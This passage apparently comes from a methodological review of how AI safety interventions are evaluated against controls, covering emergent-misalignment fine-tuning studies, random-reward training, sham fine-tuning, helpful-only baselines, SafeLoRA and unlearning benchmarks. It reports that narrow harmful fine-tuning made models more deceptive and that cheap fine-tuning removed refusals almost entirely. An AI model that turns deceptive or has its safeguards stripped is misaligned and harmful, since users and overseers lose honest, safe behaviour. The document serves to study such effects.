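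Studies of emergent misalignment have used matched controls on a larger scale. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on something narrow, such as code with security holes. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets known to cause it, including wrong medical, legal and financial advice. For twelve of the datasets, they built a control with the same prompts but good answers. They then tested every model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject it was trained on.

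They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Zero means no change, and a negative score means that the model improved.

The harmful datasets shifted the models by 0.233 on average, compared with −0.023 for the controls. The test questions alone don't explain the high scores, because although many of them invite bad behaviour, the control models faced the same questions. Lost ability is also an unlikely explanation, even though a weaker model gets more facts wrong and may look dishonest. The harmful datasets lowered ability by only 1.4 percentage points on average, against a gain of 0.1 for the controls, and the shifts had little correlation with lost ability.

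But these controls aren't strictly placebos, because good answers can be a treatment too. On deception, the harmful datasets shifted models by 0.429 and the controls by −0.114, a gap of 0.543. About a fifth of that gap comes from the good answers making models less deceptive than they were at the start. A safety study can make the reverse mistake if it compares safe answers with unsafe ones instead of neutral ones, because part of the apparent benefit is then damage the unsafe answers did to the control arm.

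Ministral-3-14B, a model from the French company Mistral, shifted by 0.275 after training on *secure* code, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. This was larger than the average shift from the harmful datasets across models. Secure code was also the only control that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, matching it only in subject and format. Domingues and colleagues treat the result as a possible confound, since training on any code may account for part of the shift they measured with insecure code. Ministral also shifted more than any other model on the harmful datasets, by an average of 0.565. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so nobody can yet tell whether the cause was the code, the unmatched prompts or an unlucky seed. Without this control, though, a researcher who trained Ministral on insecure code would probably have attributed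 the whole shift to the security flaws.

### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning has produced a surprising result with a sham control. When it is used for mathematics, a model attempts each problem several times, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In the sham version, researchers keep the problems, the attempts and the update procedure, but assign the rewards at random.

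In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with either correct or random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, correct rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole 29.1-point gain would have been attributed to the correct rewards, although they added only 7.7 points more than random ones.

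The random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Researchers still disagree about the reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test questions that had leaked into the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems that couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates why the model didn't give the memorised answers before training, and looks inside it for the mechanism that training activates.

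*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the results depend on how good the model already is at the task, not only on leaked questions. A model may be good at problems it has never seen. Other explanations concern the training algorithm, which clips each update to stop the model changing too much at once. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that with random rewards, clipped training mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability over possible answers. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts and clipping rules.

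Even without informative rewards, the sham gives the model practice on relevant prompts, which can affect the results. In an experiment from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a version of OLMo-2 received strings of random tokens instead of maths problems, along with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction apparently brought out behaviour the model already had, and some of the random updates then strengthened it.

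None of these studies trained a model to be safer. But many safety methods also use reinforcement learning on models that have already learned to refuse, so the same effect could occur there. A random-reward arm trained on the same harmful requests would show how much of the improvement comes from practice alone. Safety researchers can't infer from the mathematics results how large that share will be, or even whether practice would make refusals more or less common.

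### Irrelevant text of equal length

Safety instructions and examples in a prompt also need a control, because adding *any* text changes a model's output. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a small French language model and tested it on English tasks. Putting a list of French–English word pairs before each question seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 points, as if the model were using the list to translate. They then tried other lists of the same kind.

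| Text in front of the question | Average score on three tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.80% | |
| Relevant word pairs | 46.10% | +2.33 |
| Random, unrelated word pairs | 46.40% | +2.60 |
| English words paired with themselves | 45.40% | +1.60 |

The random pairs helped slightly more than the relevant ones. The rest of the original 5 to 9 points came from an accidental change in the comparator, because the prompts without a list had used an English answer template and the prompts with a list had used a French one. Wasserman and Beauchemin ran this unplanned check after seeing the first result, but a post hoc check is easier to believe when it undermines the researchers' own finding.

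Prompt length alone can also mislead researchers who study a model's internal activations. Adding worked examples to a prompt makes it five to eight times longer and shifts those activations. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, replaced the examples with random text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text alone produced 79% of the shift. Across ten models, the total shift barely predicted which models the examples would help (a correlation of 0.20). After Ovcharov subtracted the shift due to random text, the correlation rose to 0.65, though it falls to 0.50 without one influential model. Ovcharov points out that random text is an imperfect placebo because it differs from real examples in grammar and predictability as well as meaning. Shuffled or mislabeled examples would be closer to real ones.

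*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code-writing models can learn from their own errors. It used placebos both in the prompt and in training, with rules fixed in advance. Each model got four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks. The model solved 10 tasks when the prompt included details of the earlier error, and 12 when the prompt had the same form but no useful details. In the training experiment, a model trained on real errors solved 8 tasks, as did an untrained model, and one trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks solved 10.

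Under İşcan's rule, an intervention succeeds only if its real content outperforms both no intervention and its placebo. A method that outperforms only no intervention may still be useful, but the result doesn't show that its content is responsible for the benefit. Safety researchers could adopt this rule unchanged.

The study doesn't prove that error details are useless, as İşcan acknowledges. If the two prompt arms were independent samples, the 95% interval around the two-task gap would run from about ten tasks in the placebo's favour to about six in favour of the real details. The real details could therefore still have a benefit that many developers would want.

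### When the sham does harm

Sham training, unlike a medical placebo, may not be inert, because harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers as a sham, to test whether the damage came from the new content or from the mechanics of training. After this sham, Llama-3.2-1B complied with far fewer harmful requests than copies trained on answers written by people. When trained on its own answers to one of the two sets of questions, it became slightly safer than the original model after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe than the original with more training.

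Two reasonable sham datasets can give very different baselines. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the newness of the content causes most of the damage. If so, a sham dataset should be about as new to the model as the safety data it stands in for. Researchers can check this by comparing the probabilities that the original model assigns to the answers in each dataset.

The direction of the sham effect also varies. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, separately in each of eight languages. Training in most of the languages made Gemma-3-1B comply with far more harmful requests, often twice as many as before. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when trained and tested in English, but when trained and tested in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful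 requests as before. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests in every language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so the training may simply have damaged the model.

A sham result from one model therefore can't be used for another, and it may not hold for the same model in another language. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a claimed safety gain. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests before safety training and 12% afterwards.

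| | Sham raises compliance to 35% | Sham lowers compliance to 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Total reduction | 8 points | 8 points |
| Effect of being trained | −15 points | +7 points |
| Effect of the safety content | 23 points | 1 point |

In the left-hand case, the before-and-after comparison greatly understates the effect of the safety data. A developer who has to fine-tune the model anyway, say for customer service, would gain a lot by including that data. In the right-hand case, almost any training would have produced the improvement, and the developer could save the expense of collecting refusals. The two models are equally safe on release, which is why comparison with a sham can't replace comparison with the original model. The split also assumes that the safety answers have the same side effects as the sham answers they replace. If the refusals are much shorter than the neutral answers, for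 example, some of the 23 points may be due to length.

### Which model counts as untreated?

The equation for splitting the gain requires *H*₀, the untreated model's rate, but an untreated model can be hard to find. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test every model with and without its safeguards. They define the "pre-mitigation" model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the finished model on uncontroversial subjects. But they concede that such a model may never have existed, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, they say, the company must build a helpful-only model specially for the test.

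The pretrained model is a poor comparator for safety training, even though it always exists as the starting point for later stages, because those stages also teach the model to follow instructions and write answers people like. A pretrained model may respond to a request for a bomb recipe with more requests in the same style. It would therefore give few harmful answers without any safety training, and would give more once it learned to be helpful.

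A helpful-only model avoids that problem by keeping the helpfulness and leaving out the refusals. It gives the best estimate of what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models to be helpful-only, the models refused much less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry. But a model's label doesn't establish how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues found that the models Meta tested for cyberattack skills "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions without stating how often they refused. If a supposedly untreated model still refuses, tests that use it will understate both the safeguards' effect and the model's capabilities. A company that makes its helpful-only version by fine-tuning the finished model also adds a round of training, which has its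 own side effects.

Bowen and colleagues put 39 dangerous chemistry questions to four leading models of the time. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of them, and OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated what the models knew from multiple-choice questions, which the models almost never refused. GPT-4o and o1 got 70% to 75% right, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. These scores help to distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge. But the compliance rates only show how the products differ, not what any company's safety training achieved, because nobody outside the companies could see how each model behaved before that training.

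A company updating its own product usually compares the new version with the previous checkpoint, the last version saved before the new training. This is the right comparator for deciding whether to ship the update, but it is a poor measure of the method's strength because the previous version may already have had several rounds of safety training. A method that halves the rate of harmful answers lowers it by 20 percentage points in a model that starts at 40%, but by only one point in a model that starts at 2%.

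The remaining candidate is the original model with the safety rules written into its prompt. This is technically an active comparator, and like any other it needs careful tuning. It belongs here because fine-tuning may only teach the model to behave as it would with the rules in its prompt, and writing a prompt takes much less work.

The random-reward dispute shows that a carelessly chosen prompt can badly distort the untreated model's score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models scored substantially lower when questions were put in the official chat format, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The paper concludes that the usual test probably underestimates these models' ability before training. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Safety tests have the same weakness, since a model may comply with a harmful request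 partly because its prompt didn't say what to refuse.

Researchers can deal with this by testing both models with and without the rules. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 30% of requests without the rules and 14% with them, while the fine-tuned model gives 10% and 8%. Fine-tuning reduces harmful answers by 20 percentage points for a developer who doesn't use the rules, but by 6 for one who does. The second figure is the relevant one for most companies, since they nearly always write instructions for their models.

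Prompting is no longer a realistic alternative to fine-tuning once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone running the model can delete the rules from the prompt. Fine-tuned refusals are only somewhat harder to remove. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which inexpensive fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced the rate at which several models refused unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

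### SafeLoRA against three comparators

SafeLoRA, a widely cited method for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, shows how much these choices matter. It adjusts the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. SafeLoRA uses the difference between a pretrained model and its safety-trained version to estimate which weight changes preserve safety. When part of a LoRA update differs too much from those changes, SafeLoRA replaces it with the closest match among them.

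In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested it on four models and several harmless tasks. They used Llama Guard, an automatic judge, to count harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe questions. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, followed by the rate of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Original model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, least harmful version |
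|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Qwen-4B, school maths | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Llama-8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen-4B, multiple choice | 78.2% / 27.0% | 86.9% / 48.7% | 85.9% / 5.8% | 84.8% / 4.5% |

When models are trained on school maths, comparing SafeLoRA with the original model overstates its safety benefit for Qwen-4B and understates it for Llama-8B. Qwen-4B with SafeLoRA was 20 points less harmful than the original model and much more accurate. But ordinary LoRA training on the same problems, with no safety measure, removed 18.6 of those points. Against this sham control, SafeLoRA reduced harm by 1.5 points. Maths training alone made Llama-8B slightly more harmful, so SafeLoRA's benefit was 1.9 points against the original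 model and 3.8 against LoRA.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety at the same level of capability, and the table shows why. The least harmful version of Llama-8B reduces harm to 2.5% but keeps only 3.8 of the 22.5 points of accuracy that LoRA gained. Part of its lead over LoRA may come from having learned so little, since the original model, with no maths training, was already 1.8 points less harmful than the LoRA version. The most accurate version is a better test because it nearly matches the LoRA model at maths and is less than half as harmful. The same method fails this test on science questions, where its most accurate version is both less accurate and more harmful than LoRA. Its least harmful version there loses 6.3 points of accuracy and avoids only about six harmful answers out of 1,840.

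To make such a comparison properly, researchers need to train each method at several settings, record accuracy and harm for every saved version, and compare versions with about the same accuracy. They also need to use the same rule to choose each method's version. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had 20 versions of each model for each task and method, one from each of five passes through the data at four settings. Picking the least harmful of 20 SafeLoRA versions and the most accurate of 20 LoRA versions favours SafeLoRA on harm, which is another reason to prefer the column where both versions were chosen by accuracy.

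Capability also affects the measurement. Much of SafeLoRA's apparent 43-point reduction in Qwen-4B's harmful answers on the multiple-choice task probably comes from preserving the model's ability to write sentences, which Llama Guard then scored correctly. LoRA had trained the model to reply with a single letter, and it often did so even when asked something dangerous. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. The choice of questions also matters. After maths training, Llama-8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and more harmful on another.

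The comparison still lacks a placebo for SafeLoRA's central idea, that the difference between the pretrained and safety-trained models shows which changes are safe. Any procedure that weakens a fine-tuning update will pull the model back towards its original behaviour. Weakening alone would probably leave Llama-8B's harm on the maths task somewhere between the original model's 5.1% and LoRA's 6.9%. SafeLoRA reached 3.2%, so it may well do something more. A direct test would adjust the same updates by the same amount, but towards a randomly chosen set of changes.

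## Unlearning: the model that never saw the data

Researchers who study fine-tuning have to decide which model counts as untreated. For unlearning in the strict sense, the comparator is by definition a model retrained without the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the unlearned model apart from the retrained one.

### The definition

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the definition formally. Let *D* be the full training data, *F* the forget set, and *R* everything in *D* except *F*. Training involves chance, so training on *R* can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Write Θ_R for a model trained on *R*, and Θ′ for the model that an unlearning procedure produces from the original. Unlearning is exact if Θ′ and Θ_R have the same probability distribution. It is approximate if

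distance(distribution of Θ′, distribution of Θ_R) ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance. Researchers may compare the models' weights or only their behaviour on a set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues accept many measures of distance, but insist that the comparator is always retraining on *R*.

One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result reveals about any one person's data. It requires that for every set of models *S*,

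Pr[Θ′ ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R ∈ *S*] + δ,

and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. Suppose 10% of retrained models would name a certain person's home town correctly, just by guessing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models must name it too. A procedure whose models *never* name the town fails the definition, as does one whose models always do.

A model retrained without the deleted data is the natural comparator because a request for deletion usually concerns particular data, such as one person's records or a publisher's books. The original model may differ from the retrained one in much more than memorised sentences. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model. After unlearning, the company's model should be as good at mathematics as one trained without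 those solutions, but no better, so refusing to repeat them isn't enough. Unlearning should also preserve facts that appear elsewhere in the data, because a retrained model can still state them.

The definition concerns distributions, but one retrained model is a single draw. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning runs differed by up to nine points when only the random seed changed, so two retrained models may not match each other closely either. It makes little sense to require an unlearned model to come closer to the reference than a second retrained model would. Researchers can measure how much retrained models differ by retraining several times, at least on a small model.

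### Stand-ins for retraining

Early work on unlearning aimed for exactness. Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe SISA in *Unlearning in LLMs*. This method splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the models whose shards held the data. This saved a lot of time with image classifiers, but developers must plan for it from the start and store many more models, so it is rarely practical for language models. Retraining a model with billions of parameters for every request is prohibitively expensive. Outside researchers often can't retrain at all because they seldom have the training data, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*.

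When full retraining isn't feasible, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available stand-in and stating what it fails to capture. The good stand-in that takes the least compute repeats only the fine-tuning. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data contained nothing about them, so this reference is exactly what the definition requires. But facts that a model learned from a few answers in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts that appeared in hundreds of pretraining documents.

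The reference has to start from a model that never saw the forget set. Training the original model for longer on the retained data may leave the forget set's influence in place, so it works better as a sham control.

Another option is to train a small model twice, with and without the forget set. The comparison is exact for that model, but it may not carry over to a large one, since larger models memorise more of their training data. A developer can also use the last checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. This requires no extra training, but the checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards, so the unlearned model may differ from it for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

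Nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's dangerous knowledge, so the nearest equivalent of retraining without them is to pretrain a model on filtered data, from which a classifier or keyword list has removed texts on the subject. If the filter misses many relevant documents, this reference model keeps some of the knowledge, and weak unlearning looks adequate. If a filter for dangerous biology also removes ordinary biology, the reference model lacks both, so an unlearned model that has lost ordinary biology looks normal. Filtered pretraining takes as much compute as any other pretraining, but one filtered model can serve as the reference for every unlearning method that targets the same subject.

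### Scoring better than the reference

Many studies report how often an unlearned model still reveals the forgotten facts, and treat a lower rate as better. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate for several methods and for a reference model. The reference model's rate shows why zero is the wrong target. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and 400 TOFU questions about 20 authors. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaked information from the forget set. Indirect questions hinted at the author without giving a name, for example by mentioning a Taiwanese writer known for books on leadership.

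| Model | Leakage, direct questions | Points from the reference | Leakage, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | +74.50 | 15.60% |
| Reference (never saw the 20 authors) | 23.75% | 0 | 3.60% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.00% | −23.75 | 2.05% |
| Refusal training | 1.50% | −22.25 | 1.20% |
| CURE | 2.25% | −21.50 | 4.80% |
| RMU | 4.00% | −19.75 | 14.55% |
| NPO | 8.50% | −15.25 | 3.15% |
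| ECO | 12.75% | −11.00 | 13.85% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 58.50% | +34.75 | 22.35% |

Gradient Difference ranks first if lower scores are better. This method trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely while preserving the others. Ranking the top six methods by their distance from the reference on direct questions exactly reverses their order, because all six scored below the reference.

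The test found leaks on 95 questions (23.75%) in the reference model, which had never seen the deleted data. When the model was asked how the city of Baku had inspired one of the invented authors, its answer mentioned rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which happened to be close to the deleted answer. It had learned what such answers tend to look like from the other 180 authors. An unlearning method that scores well below 23.75% must therefore be doing something other than returning the model to the state of never having seen the data.

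Gradient Difference did so partly by damaging the model. On questions about the authors the model was meant to remember, its score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.540. Kim and colleagues also measured the probability the reference model assigned to each method's answers to the forget questions. It averaged 0.86 per token (a word or piece of a word) for the reference's own answers, but only 0.006 for Gradient Difference's. A leakage rate close to the reference's doesn't prove much by itself either. ECO came closest on direct questions, but its answers scored only 0.05 for probability.

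Kim and colleagues argue that matching the reference model is not enough, because that model still leaks information, and they prefer to minimise leakage. This makes sense if the harm comes from the answer itself, since a correctly guessed address is as useful to a stalker as a remembered one. But the comparator is then an ideal of zero leakage, and a low leakage score doesn't show that the data no longer influences the model.

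The unlearning method CURE checks a draft answer against a stored list of forbidden facts and rewrites it if the two match. On the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, it picked one of the offered answers 97% of the time but was right only 0.08% of the time. A model that knew nothing would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions, so only a system with access to the right answers could avoid them this reliably.

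*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods for models that handle both images and text, and its results show overshooting on a larger scale. It combined several measures into a forgetting score, where higher is better. The original model scored 0.687 and the reference 0.696. Eight of the ten methods beat the reference, and the best reached 0.781, a change from the original about ten times as large as the reference's. With usefulness and robustness included, the reference would have come fourth. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise the average of forgetting and usefulness, so their tuning favoured methods that went past the reference.

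A measure that differs by only 0.009 between a model that has the knowledge and one that doesn't is probably a poor measure. Chen and colleagues tested each measure by how well it distinguished models trained with the target facts from models trained without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604, fill-in-the-blank accuracy scored 0.626, and a statistical comparison with the reference model's answers scored 0.991. These figures come from one benchmark and one base model, but they are discouraging for the many studies that rely on accuracy alone.

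### What the benchmarks compare with

A few benchmarks have greatly influenced this field. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Yoon and colleagues examined how four leading benchmarks define success, and only two of the four include a retrained model.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Retrained reference | Evidence of success |
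|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes | Answer probabilities resemble the reference's |
| MUSE | News and book texts | Yes, for the privacy test | Privacy test matches the reference; low overlap with the original text and answers |
| RWKU | Knowledge of real celebrities | No | The model fails a wide range of questions and attacks |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | No | Low accuracy on multiple-choice questions |

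TOFU's main measure is the truth ratio, which compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong ones. Researchers calculate the ratio for every forget question in both the unlearned model and the reference, then run a statistical test for a difference between the two sets of values. Finding no difference counts as success, although with few questions the test may be too weak to detect one. Yoon and colleagues also point to later papers that reused TOFU's questions but left out the reference, and so tested only whether the model had stopped giving the answers, rather than whether it matched a model that never saw the data.

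MUSE applies two standards to the same model. Its privacy test measures how easily an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data, and the target is the retrained model's result. But its memorisation scores improve as overlap with the original text or the correct answers falls towards zero, even if the retrained model would show some overlap. A method that removes more than retraining would can therefore score better on memorisation and worse on privacy.

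RWKU lists the celebrities that a model should forget but not the documents from which it learned about them. The model is also supposed to keep its knowledge of closely related subjects. Thaker and colleagues object that nobody knows how much of this related knowledge *should* survive, since some of it may depend on what the model has to forget.

WMDP also lacks a reference model. Its standard method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes text about the target subject. RMU reduced accuracy on dangerous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, but accuracy on college-level virology, which RMU was supposed to preserve, also fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Without a reference model, researchers can't tell how much of the virology loss was avoidable. A model never trained on text about dangerous viruses might also know less virology, though probably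 not so much less.

### Is removing dangerous knowledge the same task?

Yoon and colleagues would not call the WMDP task unlearning. A deletion request identifies specific data, but when the instruction is to forget how to make bombs, someone has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and the training data doesn't determine which. They propose keeping the word "unlearning" for methods that imitate retraining and describing other methods by what they do, such as suppressing answers, scrambling activations, editing facts, training refusals or filtering.

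The goal of matching a model that never saw the data can conflict with the goal of preventing harm. A model retrained without any bomb-making manuals might still work out a recipe from the chemistry in its textbooks. An unlearned model that did the same would meet the strict definition of unlearning but fail any safety standard. To test for safety, a developer therefore has to compare the method not only with retraining but also with other ways of preventing the same harm that reduce the model's usefulness by the same amount.

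There are good arguments against such a narrow definition, and Yoon and colleagues discuss several of them. One is that nobody can check whether the largest models meet it. They reply that an expensive goal is still a distinct goal, and that researchers who can't afford the comparison should claim less. Another is that most people who ask for removal only want the model to stop giving certain answers. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough, but deny that stopping those answers shows the data's influence is gone. They are most willing to compromise on the word itself, and say "unlearning" could remain an umbrella term if qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" are tied to different evidence.

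*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) follows earlier work in using "untraining" for removing the influence of a dataset and "unlearning" for removing a concept or behaviour. This is nearly the reverse of what Yoon and colleagues propose, but the two papers' comparators are compatible, which matters more than the labels.

Even for safety, a model that never had the knowledge is a useful reference point. A model pretrained on filtered data would show how well a model without the dangerous knowledge scores on WMDP, and how much ordinary virology has to be lost along with that knowledge. RMU's loss of 26.5 points in virology would look much worse if a filtered model lost only five.

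### Prompts, filters and refusals

The active comparators for unlearning are easy to run, and they have rivalled some of the more elaborate methods. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tried very simple methods on tests that others had built for fine-tuning. One test used 300 questions about the Harry Potter books, which earlier researchers had tried to make Llama-2-7B forget. An instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books halved its score for familiarity with them, but fine-tuning the same model for 20 steps did better. With the instruction, the larger Llama-2-13B beat the fine-tuned 7B model, though this comparison changes both the method and the model's size. The instruction also reduced the 7B model's accuracy on a test of common sense from 57.7% to 18.9%, compared with 55.7% after 120 steps of fine-tuning.

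On TOFU, a one-line instruction had no effect, but filters worked well. A filter that used GPT-4 to check whether an answer contained information about any forgotten author blocked between 92% and 98% of the answers it should have blocked and let through more than 99% of the others. In their later paper on benchmarks, Thaker and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a text search that returned a fixed apology if a forgotten author's full name appeared in the question or the answer. The search caught every question about the forgotten authors when there were 2 or 10 of them, and 99.7% when there were 20, and it blocked no questions about the other authors. It missed one case because the text gave only a surname.

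A text search removes nothing from a model. Thaker and colleagues offered the search as evidence that the benchmark was too easy. They noted that a fixed apology fails TOFU's original criterion, because a retrained model would make up an answer instead. The search is nearly perfect when compared with the original model but fails when compared with the retrained one.

They also built a filter for WMDP, with a small classifier that decides whether a question is dangerous.

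| | Original model | RMU | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Dangerous computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.8% |
| Dangerous chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% | 34.8% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 54.1% |
| College virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 49.4% |

The classifier matched RMU on biology, did worse than RMU on computer security, and preserved far more virology knowledge. The comparison was not entirely fair, though, because the classifier had trained on half of the benchmark's questions. When Thaker and colleagues trained it instead on the documents that WMDP provides, it could not tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

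An early version of ECO, a method that garbles a question if a classifier flags it, also benefited from the test's format. The test software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the names of harmless subjects often contained the word "college". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on that word. Without the line, it classified only 37% of questions correctly.

After these results, researchers could no longer conclude from a good benchmark score that fine-tuning had removed knowledge. The score showed only that the model had stopped answering certain questions, which a filter could achieve for much less money. Later studies used harder questions. On Kim and colleagues' indirect questions, ECO reduced leakage only from 15.60% to 13.85%. RMU, which changes the weights, did slightly worse (14.55%), and the instruction in the prompt increased leakage to 22.35%. CURE,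 a kind of filter applied to the answer instead of the question, came close to the reference with 4.80%. So the harder test exposed weak filters without showing that fine-tuning is better.

Thaker and colleagues also combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a remembered one. The retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse declined both, and ECO answered both in full. The retrained model's response defines what a good response looks like here, which isn't obvious from the questions alone.

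Refusal training is probably the most important active comparator for dangerous knowledge, since commercial models already have it. In Kim and colleagues' test on TOFU, it leaked less than the reference, but the model's score on questions about real authors and world facts fell from 0.93 to 0.13. They used a toolkit's default settings, so a carefully tuned version might lower that score much less. WMDP can't provide a fair comparison either, because its questions are multiple-choice, and Bowen and colleagues found that models almost never refuse those. A model that reliably refuses real requests for help with a weapon could therefore score as if it had no protection. A fair test would put open-ended requests to both the refusing model and the unlearned one.

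Once the weights are public, users can remove a filter as easily as a prompt, so it is no longer an option. Thaker and colleagues assumed that users reach the model only through the developer's service. They add that if a company has already released the weights, unlearning for privacy may be pointless, because old copies will keep the data. That objection is weaker for dangerous knowledge, which a developer can remove *before* the first release. With public weights, the remaining comparators are refusal training and filtered pretraining, because these safeguards are within the weights. For deletion requests, filters also require the company to keep a copy of information it agreed to delete. The text search needs a list of the people it should protect, and CURE needs the deleted facts themselves.

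### A model left alone and a model destroyed

A test of unlearning can make a method look successful when it has failed, either by leaving the model practically unchanged or by damaging it so badly that it can't answer anything. Researchers need to know how both kinds of failure would score.

Ataee and Triantafillou found examples of each among 12 published methods by looking inside the models. For each weight, they measured how strongly the model's error on a text responds to a small change in that weight. They then calculated how far the whole pattern of sensitivities had shifted after unlearning:

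shift = ‖pattern before − pattern after‖ / ‖pattern before‖ × 100%.

They did this for three sets of texts, on the target subject, neighbouring subjects the model should keep, and general writing. If no shift reached 1.5%, they classed the method as a "no-op". If general writing shifted by more than 1%, and by at least three-quarters as much as the more affected of the other two sets, they classed it as "globally destructive". The remaining methods had changed the model without breaking it. Ataee and Triantafillou then measured how much of the lost WMDP accuracy a standard recovery test restored.

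| Effect on Llama-3.1-8B | Shift on target subject | Shift on general writing | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (3 methods) | up to 0.08% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but working (5 methods) | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Destroyed (3 methods) | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The methods that look best on the last column alone are those that did nothing and those that destroyed the model. The test could recover no lost knowledge from the untouched models because they had lost none, and the destroyed models could no longer use any knowledge. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, cut accuracy by 55% on the target and 57% on neighbouring subjects, so it was hardly selective.

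Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in models for images and text. Gradient ascent had the highest robustness score of the ten methods, 0.881 compared with 0.776 for the reference, but its usefulness score was 0.066, compared with 0.444 for the reference.

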